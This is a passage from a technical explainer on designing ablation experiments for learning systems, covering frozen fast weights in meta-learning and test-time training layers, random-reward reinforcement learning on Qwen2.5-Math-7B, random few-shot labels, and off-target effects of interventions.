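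Freezing the updates at test time takes little compute, and both arms share the same slow weights, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the gap in results. But the network was never trained with its updates frozen, and some of the drop in performance may come from that mismatch. Zeroing the compressed document memories discussed earlier has the same problem.

Retraining removes the mismatch between training and testing, but it takes far more compute, and the new network differs from the old one partly by chance. It may also need different settings. If the experimenter tuned the learning rate for the version with updates and reuses it for the version without, the comparison favours the version with updates.

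Switching off updates at test time is the relevant test for someone who wants to save computation by freezing a finished model. To decide whether to build updates into the next model, developers need the results of retraining without them.

### Freezing a meta-learned network

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) reports both ablations on MAML, a popular method for learning from very few examples. In each task, an image classifier has to tell apart five new categories after seeing one or five labelled images of each. An inner loop takes a few gradient steps on those images. An outer loop, which runs only in training, adjusts the starting weights so that the inner loop works well.

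The researchers wanted to know whether the inner loop teaches the network new ways of describing images or whether the starting weights already describe them well enough. They separated the "head", the final layer, from the "body", everything before it. The head has to change because its first output might stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next, but the body may not have to.

They first trained the network as usual and froze its body at test time. Then they trained a new network, ANIL (for "almost no inner loop"), whose body never changed in the inner loop, even during training. The table gives accuracy on miniImageNet, a standard set of photographs, where random guessing would score 20%.

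| What the inner loop changes in training | What it changes at test time | One example per category | Five examples per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and body | Head and body | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Head and body | Head only | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Head only | Head only | 46.7% | 61.5% |

Neither ablation changed the accuracy much. The loss of about two points with five examples is larger than the typical variation between training runs, which is roughly half a point, so the body's updates may have helped a little. On handwritten characters, the retrained network was more accurate than the original, scoring 96.2% against 93.7% with one example and 98.0% against 96.4% with five. On one simulated robot task, it earned an average reward of 363.2, against 170.4 for the original. Retraining without an update can therefore also show that the update was hurting performance.

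Raghu and colleagues then removed the head at test time and classified each new image by its similarity to the labelled ones. A network trained with a head scored 48.0% with one example and 62.2% with five, as good as before. But a network trained without a head scored only 38.3% and 43.0%, and a network with random weights scored 32.9% and 43.2%. The head and its updates were therefore unnecessary at test time but important in training, which is the case in the top right cell of the earlier table. Freezing alone would not have shown their importance in training.

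The version without a head has no inner loop at test time, but it still learns from the labelled images by comparing each new image with them. Removing weight updates therefore doesn't show that a system has stopped learning from its input.

### A network that needs its body to change

In *BOIL*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) tried the opposite design. Their inner loop changes only the body and leaves the head frozen, both in training and at test time. With five examples per category, this design beat both alternatives, especially when the test images came from another domain.

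| Trained on | Tested on | Head and body change (MAML) | Head only (ANIL) | Body only (BOIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 61.75% | 63.04% | 66.45% |
| Cars | Cars | 53.23% | 61.95% | 75.18% |
| miniImageNet | Cars | 44.56% | 46.55% | 50.64% |
| Cars | miniImageNet | 30.64% | 35.38% | 44.51% |

The researchers also tested each body on its own, before and after its inner updates, by matching new images to the average of the labelled images in each category. On miniImageNet, the body from MAML scored 64.61% before the updates and 64.47% after them, while the body from BOIL went from 32.03% to 64.61%. The two networks have the same architecture and score almost the same after the updates, but freezing BOIL's body would lower its score by more than 30 points. How much a network relies on its updates depends on how it was trained, so freezing one checkpoint is weak evidence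 about other networks with the same design.

Oh, Yoo and colleagues largely reproduced the earlier measurements, but their results with BOIL count against concluding from those measurements that changing the body is useless. Raghu and colleagues had noted that they studied mainly standard benchmarks and that other algorithms might learn more during the inner loop. BOIL's advantage may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the settings suited it better than the other two methods, as its designers acknowledge. They report that it still performed best when each method had settings that suited it.

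Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-ticket*, suggest why MAML's body changes so little. They found that the inner gradients reaching the end of the body shrink almost to zero during training. If the inner steps are small, the outer loop ends near a point where the loss is flat, so the inner loop has almost no slope to follow. They call the argument rough, and it assumes that the gradient vanishes on each task, whereas the outer loop only drives the average gradient over tasks to zero. They add that reusing the same features may be a poor strategy for images from an unfamiliar domain.

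### Training with the gradient reversed

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising retrained ablation, which reversed the sign of the inner gradient in test-time training layers. Each update to the fast weights then increases the inner loss, so f_W(k) matches v less well. If the layer works by memorising which value belongs to which key, this change should ruin the model's results.

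They trained three models from scratch with the reversed gradient and kept it reversed at test time: a language model and a model that draws new views of a scene, both built on a design called LaCT, and an image classifier called ViTTT. Perplexity, the measure for the language model, is the exponential of its average loss per token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. PSNR measures how closely a drawn view matches the real one.

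| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | PSNR of new views, in dB (higher is better) | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Queries replaced with keys | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Gradient ascent matched gradient descent on all three tasks. Using the key in place of the query when reading the memory also made almost no difference, which is odd if the query is supposed to look something up. The slightly better perplexity under ascent may not be a real advantage, because Liu and colleagues give no range over repeated training runs. Each language model took about 56 hours to train on eight A100 processors, and long training times are the usual difficulty with retrained ablations.

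Liu and colleagues read these results as evidence against the view that the layer memorises at test time. In a further experiment, they ran trained models with more inner steps per token than in training. The inner loss fell, but results on the actual task got worse. This is weaker evidence, because the slow weights had adapted to the original number of steps, and a layer that does memorise could also do worse when that number changes. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the decline to this mismatch. Extra steps don't always hurt results, either. The model in *GradMem* (2026) writes a passage into memory by gradient descent and then has to answer without seeing the passage. Extra write steps lowered its inner loss and raised the share of exactly correct answers.

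Their alternative account is that the layer is a form of linear attention. They prove that if the inner network ends in a linear layer without a bias, its output after any number of updates has the form

output = q̂ (S₀ + Σ k̂ᵢᵀ v̂ᵢ)

where S₀ is the starting state, and q̂, k̂ᵢ and v̂ᵢ are vectors that the network derives from the queries, keys and values. (They write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the products.) They then retrained the language model with one part after another removed. Updating only the last layer of the inner network lowered perplexity to 15.93, a result reminiscent of ANIL. Reducing the whole mechanism to standard linear attention raised it to 16.80, only 0.37 above the baseline. This is good evidence that much of the machinery designed to improve memorisation is unnecessary.

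But all of these models still write to their state after each chunk of text. The ablations remove only refinements of the update, so they don't show how well a model would do without updates. Linear attention is also a memory, in the same sense as Schmidhuber's matrix. The experiments do count against the more specific idea that the layer helps because it fits values to keys, and helps more the better it fits them.

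### Five arms on a finished model

In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) instead changed only the updates of trained models, without retraining them. The two models, TTT-Linear-760M (760 million parameters) and TTT-Linear-1.3B (1.3 billion), use test-time training layers in place of attention. Hu tested them on 49 passages of *War and Peace*, each 2,048 tokens long, and reset the fast weights before each passage. All arms predicted the same 100,303 tokens.

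| What the inner loop does | Perplexity, 760M model | Perplexity, 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal updates | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Updates without the prediction term | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| The same, with matched norms | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No updates (frozen) | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Freezing the fast weights more than quadrupled perplexity, so these models depend heavily on their updates. This is unsurprising, because earlier text influences their later predictions mainly through the fast weights. The result places the models in the bottom row of the table of outcomes, but determining their column would require training a model without the updates.

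For the smaller model, gradient ascent was about 48 times worse than freezing the fast weights. Reversing an update puts something harmful into the fast weights instead of leaving them unchanged. Anyone who tested only gradient ascent would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the updates contribute.

The prediction term is the part of the update that corrects earlier errors. In the plain delta rule it is −η(Wk)kᵀ, which removes the old value under a key before the new one goes in. TTT-Linear normalises the prediction before comparing it with the target. This gives every prediction the same length, so only a change in direction can lower the inner loss, and a term that merely shrinks the prediction has no effect. Hu shows that the prediction term almost cancels out with the model's initial settings, even though the plain equation implies a working delta rule from the start. The term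 has an effect in the trained models because training has given the channels of the normalised vector different weights.

In the trained 760M model, the prediction term's norm, or length, averaged about 27% of that of the whole gradient. Removing the term changes the direction of each update and can also change its size. If perplexity then rises, the cause might simply be updates of the wrong size. Norm matching controls for this by rescaling what remains of each token's gradient to its original length:

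matched gradient = g_target × ‖g‖ / ‖g_target‖

Here g is the full gradient and g_target is what remains after the removal. Perplexity rose from 12.77 to 13.15 without norm matching and to 13.13 with it, so the size of the updates explains very little of the increase. The correction factor averaged only 1.017, so there was little to correct. Norm matching is incomplete because it equalises each token's contribution but not the sum of the contributions within a chunk, where some may cancel.

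Removing the prediction term raises loss per token by 0.029, and freezing the weights raises it by 1.445. Hu warns against treating the ratio of the two, 2%, as error correction's share of the updates' value, because the parts were trained together and the rest of the update still depends on the current prediction through the normalisation. The increase from removing the prediction term was also close to zero early in each stretch of text and generally larger later, so a longer stretch might have given a higher percentage.

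### How a network absorbs a flipped sign

Gradient ascent made no difference to Liu and colleagues' models but ruined Hu's. A few lines of algebra show how both results can be true.

Take a layer with the dot-product loss and a matrix memory. Network A uses gradient ascent, starts from W₀, and passes what it reads through an output matrix P. After n tokens its memory is

W_A = W₀ − η Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Network D uses ordinary descent. It has the same keys, values and queries, but its starting matrix is −W₀ and its output matrix is −P. After the same n tokens its memory is

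W_D = −W₀ + η Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ = −W_A

When both networks read with a query q, the two minus signs in D cancel:

(−P) W_D q = (−P)(−W_A) q = P W_A q

The two networks give identical outputs for every possible text. A's memory may store a value of 3 as −3, but the output matrix turns it back into 3, so the memory holds the same information with either sign.

Hu proves this for inner networks with hidden layers too. Flipping the sign of the last layer also flips the sign of the gradient for the hidden weights. This cancels the reversed direction of the step, so the hidden weights follow the same path in both networks. The proof requires that the last layer have no bias and that extra operations such as momentum treat a gradient and its negative symmetrically. In the ViTTT code, the ascent option reverses the updates of only one of two branches, so the signs must flip only in that branch.

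In the earlier notation, the retrained comparison is between S(descent, descent) and S(ascent, ascent). The signs of the starting matrix and the output matrix are learned, so training can produce an ascent network that does exactly what a descent network does. Hu's test on the finished models compares S(descent, descent) with S(descent, ascent). The output matrix still has the sign learned for descent, so every value has the wrong sign.

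Liu and colleagues themselves explain the result by saying that the learned projections absorb the flipped sign. But if an ascent network can compute exactly what a descent network computes, their equal scores can't be evidence that neither has a memory, because two perfect memories would also score equally. The algebra only guarantees that a matching network exists, and two separate training runs may well find different solutions. It also doesn't affect their other findings, including the one about replacing queries with keys.

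Whether a network can offset a switch from descent to ascent by changing a sign elsewhere depends on the loss. Under squared error, descent moves the value u that the memory returns for a key of length 1 to (1 − η)u + ηv, which is closer to the target v. Ascent moves it to (1 + η)u − ηv, which is further away, and no change of sign elsewhere turns one rule into the other. Hu used squared error to train a small classifier with eight classes under each rule. Over three training runs, accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent. Ascent hurt performance far less here than in the language models that had already been trained, because the rest of the network could adapt.

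### What the two experiments leave open

Neither paper tests the other's models. The LaCT and ViTTT models use the dot-product loss, for which the symmetry holds under the conditions above, while TTT-Linear uses a normalised squared error, for which it has not been shown. Freezing TTT-Linear therefore can't prove that LaCT relies on its updates. Freezing a trained LaCT model would test this directly, without new training. Testing whether TTT-Linear needs its updates, or only relies on them because it was trained with them, would take more compute, because someone would have to train it from scratch with its fast weights fixed or the layers replaced.

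Hu's language-model results also come from one novel, which is famous and may well have been in the training data. The slow weights could therefore already hold some of its text. I expect that would make freezing less harmful, so the large effect is probably real. The 3% effect of the prediction term is much less certain. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so 100,303 of them provide less evidence than the same number of independent tokens would, and Hu reports no margin of error for this reason. A novel is also a poor test of error correction, since it rarely requires a model to replace an outdated fact. A text that gives someone's address and later changes it would test that directly.

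A frozen model's score is easier to interpret with an upper reference point. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests each item under three conditions. A frozen model sees the whole document in the first condition and only the last part in the second. In the third, the model's fast weights change as it processes the whole document in chunks, and it then answers with only the last part in view. If the scores were 80%, 50% and 62%, seeing the rest of the document would add 30 points, and the fast weights would recover 12 of them, or 40%.

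The model sees the same text when it answers in the second and third conditions, so the 12 points must come through the weights. They don't have to come from facts in the document, though. Swapping in fast weights from a different document of the same type and length would test whether they do.

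## Replacing the learning signal with random values

Instead of freezing an update channel, an experimenter can leave the updates running and remove only the information that guides them. For the support agent, this would mean shuffling the reports of whose problem had gone away before the agent writes its notes. The agent would still write 200 notes about real tickets, but what they said about which fixes worked would be unreliable. (Placebo content replaces the notes themselves.)

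This test needs three arms: no updates, updates on a random signal, and updates on the true signal. Suppose a model scores 40% without training and 48% after training on the true signal. If it scores 46% after training on a random signal, six of the eight points gained did not require a correct signal. If it scores 32%, the random signal made the model worse, and comparing only the two trained models would suggest that the true signal added 16 points when it added eight.

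### Rewards and relative advantage

The best-known experiment of this kind tests reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model writes an answer to a problem, and a program compares the final result with the known answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward is the learning signal used to update the model's weights.

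A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in an answer with a negative advantage. If all 16 answers get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the group produces no update.

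In this ablation, a coin flip decides each reward. Each answer's advantage then averages zero whatever its quality, so without some further mechanism the training should have no preferred direction. This applies even to a good model, because most of its answers would be right whether they were rewarded or penalised.

### Random rewards on a mathematics model

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the results after 300 training steps.

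| What earned a reward of 1 | Accuracy | Gain over no training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.4% | |
| The correct answer | 78.5% | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 70.8% | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 63.2% | 13.8 points |

By the recovery measure used earlier for memory, coin flips preserved 74% of the benefit of correct rewards.

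The researchers also varied the probability of a reward. Values of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 eventually raised accuracy by about 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, about 98% of groups contain no reward and therefore produce no update. At exactly zero, no group produced an update and accuracy did not change. This condition works like a sham update and rules out an effect from running the training loop alone.

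The gain in the wrong-answer arm is weaker evidence than the gain in the random arm that the model can improve without useful information. Shao and colleagues took the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. Many of these answers were close to correct, so rewarding them could still favour mostly sound reasoning. The model also trained on a different selection of problems than in the random arm.

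The ranking of the arms also depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, rewarding the box had raised accuracy to 71.4% and coin-flip rewards had raised it to 65.0%, but by step 300 the coin-flip arm was ahead.

The random-reward gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models changed little or got worse under random and wrong rewards. Even for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Shao and colleagues describe clear improvements only from the non-random rewards. Smaller models also tended to benefit less.

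### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues looked to clipping, a safety limit inside GRPO, to explain how random rewards could push a model in a consistent direction. GRPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers, so the model gradually moves away from the version that wrote them. GRPO tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It ignores any further push upwards once the ratio rises above 1.2, and any further push downwards once it falls below 0.8.

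Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while the ratio of its new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above 1.2 and the downward pushes below 0.8, so the remaining pushes move the token back towards its old probability. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and clipping can pull it back from either side. A token at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this token never reaches its upper limit, and clipping can only pull it up. Clipping would therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write.

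Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it and made up the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%.

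To check whether the code was helping, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer by saying it would use Python. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. This suggests why the effect depends on the model, since strengthening an existing behavior, such as writing code, helps only if that behavior improves accuracy. OLMo2-7B-SFT, for example, wrote code in 98% of its answers and got 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

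When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was just as large, so code can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that training may also strengthen other useful behaviors, such as not repeating text.

The evidence about clipping is more disputed. Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways, and on average accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Two of these ways also cut the number of gradient steps to an eighth, which could alone explain the lack of improvement. The third kept the number of steps the same, and its results varied greatly between runs, some of which reached high accuracy.

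Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, using the same model and matching settings, and drew the opposite conclusion. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

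That calculation compares sizes at a single step, so it can't show which part has more effect over many updates. Under random rewards the ordinary part has no consistent direction, so much of it cancels over time, while a small bias can accumulate. If the ordinary part were independent from one update to the next and the bias always pointed the same way, the ordinary part's total would grow with the square root of the number of updates and the bias's total in proportion to that number. By this rough argument, the two totals would be equal after 17², or 289, updates.

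The unclipped runs that improved are stronger evidence that clipping isn't necessary for improvement. But both teams saw large differences between unclipped runs, so the two teams' results may differ only by chance.

### Test problems in the training data

Random rewards might also help a model recall answers it has already seen. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's original training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On 100 problems from a newer test, it never reproduced the missing text exactly. Chance or mathematical skill could hardly explain these results, so the leak itself is well established.

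The researchers then generated arithmetic expressions that the model could not have seen, each with five or ten steps. They trained it on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable results with at most marginal gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Reversing the correct rewards made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked data explains the gains on MATH-500. They think clipping also contributes, because it strengthens answers the model already gives a high probability, such as memorised ones. On ten-step arithmetic, a typical token starts at a probability of about 0.5, where clipping does not have this one-sided effect.

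However, the arithmetic test changed other things besides the leak. It trained the model on a different kind of problem, and it graded the correct reward by closeness to the answer because exact matches on long decimals were too rare. Writing Python without running it may also help little with arithmetic. If so, an explanation based on useful habits would predict the same failure.

AIME, an American mathematics competition, allows a closer comparison because the same trained models from the original experiment were tested on both older and newer questions. On the 2024 questions, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after all the models were released, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the gains from the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. This fits the leak explanation,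 but each year has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer ones are simply less like what the model knows.

Shao and colleagues report that the model also keeps its accuracy when someone changes the numbers in familiar benchmark questions. It could do this by recalling a stored method, but not by recalling a stored answer. When they changed the story around the numbers, the model stopped writing code. Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of the solutions the model produced from incomplete problems. The model's tendency to write code may therefore come partly from leaked solutions, in which case the two explanations overlap.

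*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect inside the network and links certain layers to a switch from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition assumes part of the conclusion, because some questions would change from wrong to right through better formatting or chance.

Chen and colleagues reject the explanation that the gains come from leaked test problems. They found that a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model also improved under random rewards. In one unclipped run, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the test problems, did not improve as much.

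The result for the smaller model suggests that a leak isn't enough to produce a large gain. The Llama result doesn't show that a leak is unnecessary, because both the model it was built from and the model that taught it show signs of contamination on MATH-500, according to Chen and colleagues. They also limited the Llama model's answers to 8,192 tokens, so some of its gain could come from learning to finish within the limit.

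Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are right. With correct rewards, the right answers' rewards exceed the group average by a total of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards reduce this total by an amount that depends on the coin flips. For 16 answers, the expected reduction is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The reduction also varies less when 14 are right, which helps explain why strong models have smoother training curves.

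It does not explain why their accuracy rises. The expected reduction is also n(G − n)/G, the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given, so the right answers still have an average advantage of zero, however strong the model is.

### An understated starting score

Part of the gain may also come from a starting score, 49.4%, that was too low. In a blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers significantly understated the models' performance before training, for reasons including unsuitable prompts, poor extraction of answers and limits on length. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. Some of the official scores came from prompts with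 worked examples, so the test conditions didn't always match, but a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat such a prompt.

The appendix of *Spurious Rewards* contains evidence for this objection. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 49.4% and 63.2% with four ordinary prompts, and the default prompt gave the lowest score. It scored 68.8% with meaningless Latin placeholder text before each problem.

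| Starting point | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt (49.4%) | 21.4 points | 29.1 points |
| Best ordinary prompt (63.2%) | 7.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Placeholder text (68.8%) | 2.0 points | 9.7 points |

The trained models in this table used the default prompt, so the last two rows are only a rough comparison. Shao and colleagues also say that randomly chosen text does not always help, and choosing a prompt by its test score overstates its benefit. Even so, most of the improvement from training with random rewards was available without changing any weights. Training with correct rewards still scores 7.7 points higher than training with random ones, whatever the starting score.

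Readable formatting explains only some of this. The checking program could read 78.9% of answers under the default prompt and 84.1% with the placeholder text. If unreadable answers count as wrong, accuracy among the readable ones rose from 63% to 82%. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the model did much better without the chat template, the fixed markup that wraps a conversation. They think much of the apparent gain from training is adaptation to that markup.

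As of October 2026, the dispute over the cause is unresolved. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and add that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability. Chen and colleagues dispute the role of clipping and cite a 2025 paper by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. There may be no single cause. When a poor prompt leaves room for improvement, a model with useful habits or memorised solutions can improve without feedback on which answers are right.

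### Random labels in few-shot prompts

An earlier version of this test used few-shot prompts and left the model's weights unchanged. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new case. The examples are the channel and their labels are the signal, so the three arms are no examples, examples with random labels, and examples with correct labels.

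*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), by Min and colleagues, reports that using random labels in the examples barely lowered accuracy across various classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect, and the format of the answer. When the model did not know the possible labels, replacing them with random English words worked significantly better than giving no labels. Models trained specifically to learn from examples relied almost entirely on such simple cues.

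Later work narrowed the conclusion. Yoo and colleagues (2022) found in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that how much correct labels mattered varied considerably between tasks and experimental settings. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them. Large models tended to follow the reversed labels, while small models mostly kept to what they had learned in training.

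With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so a model may fall back on what it already knows, either because it ignores the labels or because it notices they are inconsistent. Reversed labels are consistent, so a model that learns from them will give wrong answers. A small drop in performance under random labels therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to learn from labels. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiment, random rewards produced little change, while inverted rewards ruined performance.

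The placeholder text from 2025 is a more extreme test than random labels because it contains no examples, labels or instructions. It still raised accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Information in the prompt can't explain that gain, so the text must have changed how the model used abilities it already had.

### What the random arm supports

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the default prompt, 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained did not require rewards that tracked correctness. This result concerns only the content of the signal, for one model and one test. The updates still had an effect, because the model trained on coin flips scored far higher than the untrained one under the same prompt, and freezing the weights would have removed that gain. Correct rewards produced more improvement on MATH-500 than random ones, and only correct rewards produced steady gains on the unseen arithmetic.

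If correct rewards improve a model's results and random rewards don't, as with OLMo2-7B, the content of the signal was necessary for the gain in that experiment. But it may have been necessary only for choosing between methods the model already used, not for learning new mathematics. One way to help distinguish these explanations is to test the trained and untrained models on problems they can't have seen, giving the untrained model the best available prompt.

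The summary on the conference page for *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or wrong rewards as a routine control and testing on several model families. Coin flips are a flawed control because they also change how often the model updates. With 16 answers per problem, a fair coin almost never gives them all the same reward, so practically every problem produces an update. Correct rewards produce no update when the model gets all 16 right or all 16 wrong. To avoid this difference, the experimenter can compute the correct rewards and then shuffle them among the answers to each problem. This keeps the number of rewarded answers per problem the same but randomizes which answers are rewarded.

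## Finding out what else the ablation changed

Coin-flip rewards change how often a model updates as well as what it learns from. Most ablations have side effects like this. Stopping the support agent's note-writing also removes a model call from every ticket, and may leave the agent relying on old files in its working directory. Either change could raise or lower the success rate, so an experimenter who only compared that rate with the live arm's would attribute the whole difference to the notes.

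In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward sets out conditions that an intervention must meet before its result counts as evidence about a cause. The most important one here is that the intervention affects the outcome only through the variable it is meant to change. The intervention must also be unrelated to other causes of the outcome. A team would break this second condition if it ran the live arm in the morning and the frozen arm at night, when the model provider's servers were overloaded, even if freezing the memory changed nothing else.

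Researchers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it also reaches the outcome by a route that bypasses X, like a thick finger that presses two keys at once. A pill, for example, can help patients through its ingredients and through their expectation of getting better. If the two routes don't interact, the measured drop is a sum:

measured drop = effect through the channel + off-target effect

The off-target effect can raise or lower the score. Suppose the notes add 8 points, but the frozen agent gains 3 because it no longer runs out of time while writing them. The measured drop is then 5 points, which understates the notes' effect.

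### A drug that impaired learning by more than one route

The best-known precedent comes from research on rats. When two connected neurons are active together, the connection between them can strengthen and stay stronger for hours or longer. Many neuroscientists think the brain stores some of what it learns through this process, called long-term potentiation, so it is a rough biological counterpart of an update rule. In the hippocampus, which rats need to find their way, much long-term potentiation depends on a molecule called the NMDA receptor, which the drug AP5 blocks.

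In *Selective Impairment of Learning and Blockade of Long-Term Potentiation by an N-Methyl-D-Aspartate Receptor Antagonist, AP5* (1986), Morris, Anderson and colleagues infused AP5 into rats' brains and tested the rats in a water maze, a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. Normal rats soon learn to find the platform using landmarks in the room, but the rats on AP5 learned this poorly. The researchers confirmed that the channel was off by showing that the drug blocked potentiation in living animals. They also used a visual discrimination as a control task, and the drug did not impair learning of it.

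Two papers from 1995 showed that this was not enough. In *Distinct Components of Spatial Learning Revealed by Prior Training and NMDA Receptor Blockade*, Bannerman, Good and colleagues first trained rats in one water maze without the drug. When these rats then received AP5 and moved to a new maze, they learned the new platform's position almost normally. In *Spatial Learning without NMDA Receptor-Dependent Long-Term Potentiation*, Saucier and Cain used NPC17742, another drug that blocks the same receptor. Rats that already knew the general requirements of the task learned the platform's position normally, although the drug blocked potentiation in the part of the hippocampus where the researchers measured it.

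If the drugs had only prevented rats from storing a location, prior training elsewhere should not have helped. But an untrained rat also has to learn that there is a platform and that swimming along the wall won't lead to it. Drugs of this kind can also disturb movement and perception. The two papers disagree about which of these matters. Bannerman and colleagues found that non-spatial training did not remove the deficit, while Saucier and Cain found that it did.

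Neither result rules out a role for potentiation. The prior training came before the drug, so the rats may have stored what they learned through the same process that the drug later blocked.

A support agent whose memory is frozen before the first ticket can't record how the ticketing system works, and it may do badly for that reason alone. If its memory is instead frozen after 50 tickets, just before a new product appears, a gap between its performance and the live agent's is more likely to reflect what the live agent learned about the product.

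A control task can reveal only side effects that would make that task harder. Performance on the visual task was unharmed, but telling two things apart by sight apparently didn't require whatever the untrained rats were missing.

### Six common faults

| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The ablated arm has shorter prompts or makes fewer calls | Irrelevant text or discarded updates restore part of the score | Add placebo content or sham updates |
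| The ablation feeds the system inputs unlike any in its training | The score depends on what replaces the missing values, or the output is malformed | Use values from real runs, or train with the channel sometimes off |
| State leaks through files, caches or normalisation statistics | The frozen arm keeps improving, or its stored state changes | Start each arm in a clean copy, and compare all stored state before and after |
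| Another channel takes over | Removing either channel does little, but removing both does a lot | Remove the channels together as well as separately |
| The ablation removes several parts at once | Quantities that the tested part shouldn't control also change | Remove one part at a time, or claim only the joint effect |
| Both arms feed one shared learner | The arms' scores rise and fall together | Give each arm its own store and its own learner |

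Leaks are the easiest of these to overlook, because the experimenter may have properly frozen the obvious store. A coding agent without notes can still read a script it left behind yesterday, or the history of its own changes in the project's version control. A neural network can leak through its normalisation layers, which in many image networks standardise internal values using a stored average and variance. In common software libraries, a network running in training mode updates the stored average and variance with every batch of images, so it keeps adapting even if the experimenter has switched off the optimiser and none of its weights change. Suppose a value has a stored average of 0 but averages 2 on the new images, and each batch moves the stored average a tenth of the remaining distance towards 2. After ten batches, the stored average is about 1.3.

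A second channel that takes over is a different sort of problem. If the support agent loses its notes and turns to its old files instead, the ablation may have been perfectly clean, since the agent uses the files only because the notes are gone. Suppose it solves 60% of tickets with both, 58% without the notes, 59% without the files and 45% without either. The two-point drop correctly measures what the company would lose by deleting the notes alone. It is a poor measure of how much the agent was using them. (Testing every combination of channels is a factorial design, which the next section covers.)

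The shared learner problem mostly affects companies that test on live customers. Suppose half the customers get an agent that writes summaries and the other half get one that stores raw transcripts, but both agents read and write the same file. With separate files, they might succeed on 65% and 55% of tickets. With the shared file, both might score about 60%, hiding a real ten-point difference. A tester can find such a connection with little effort by planting a harmless made-up word in one arm's notes and searching for it in the other arm's prompts.

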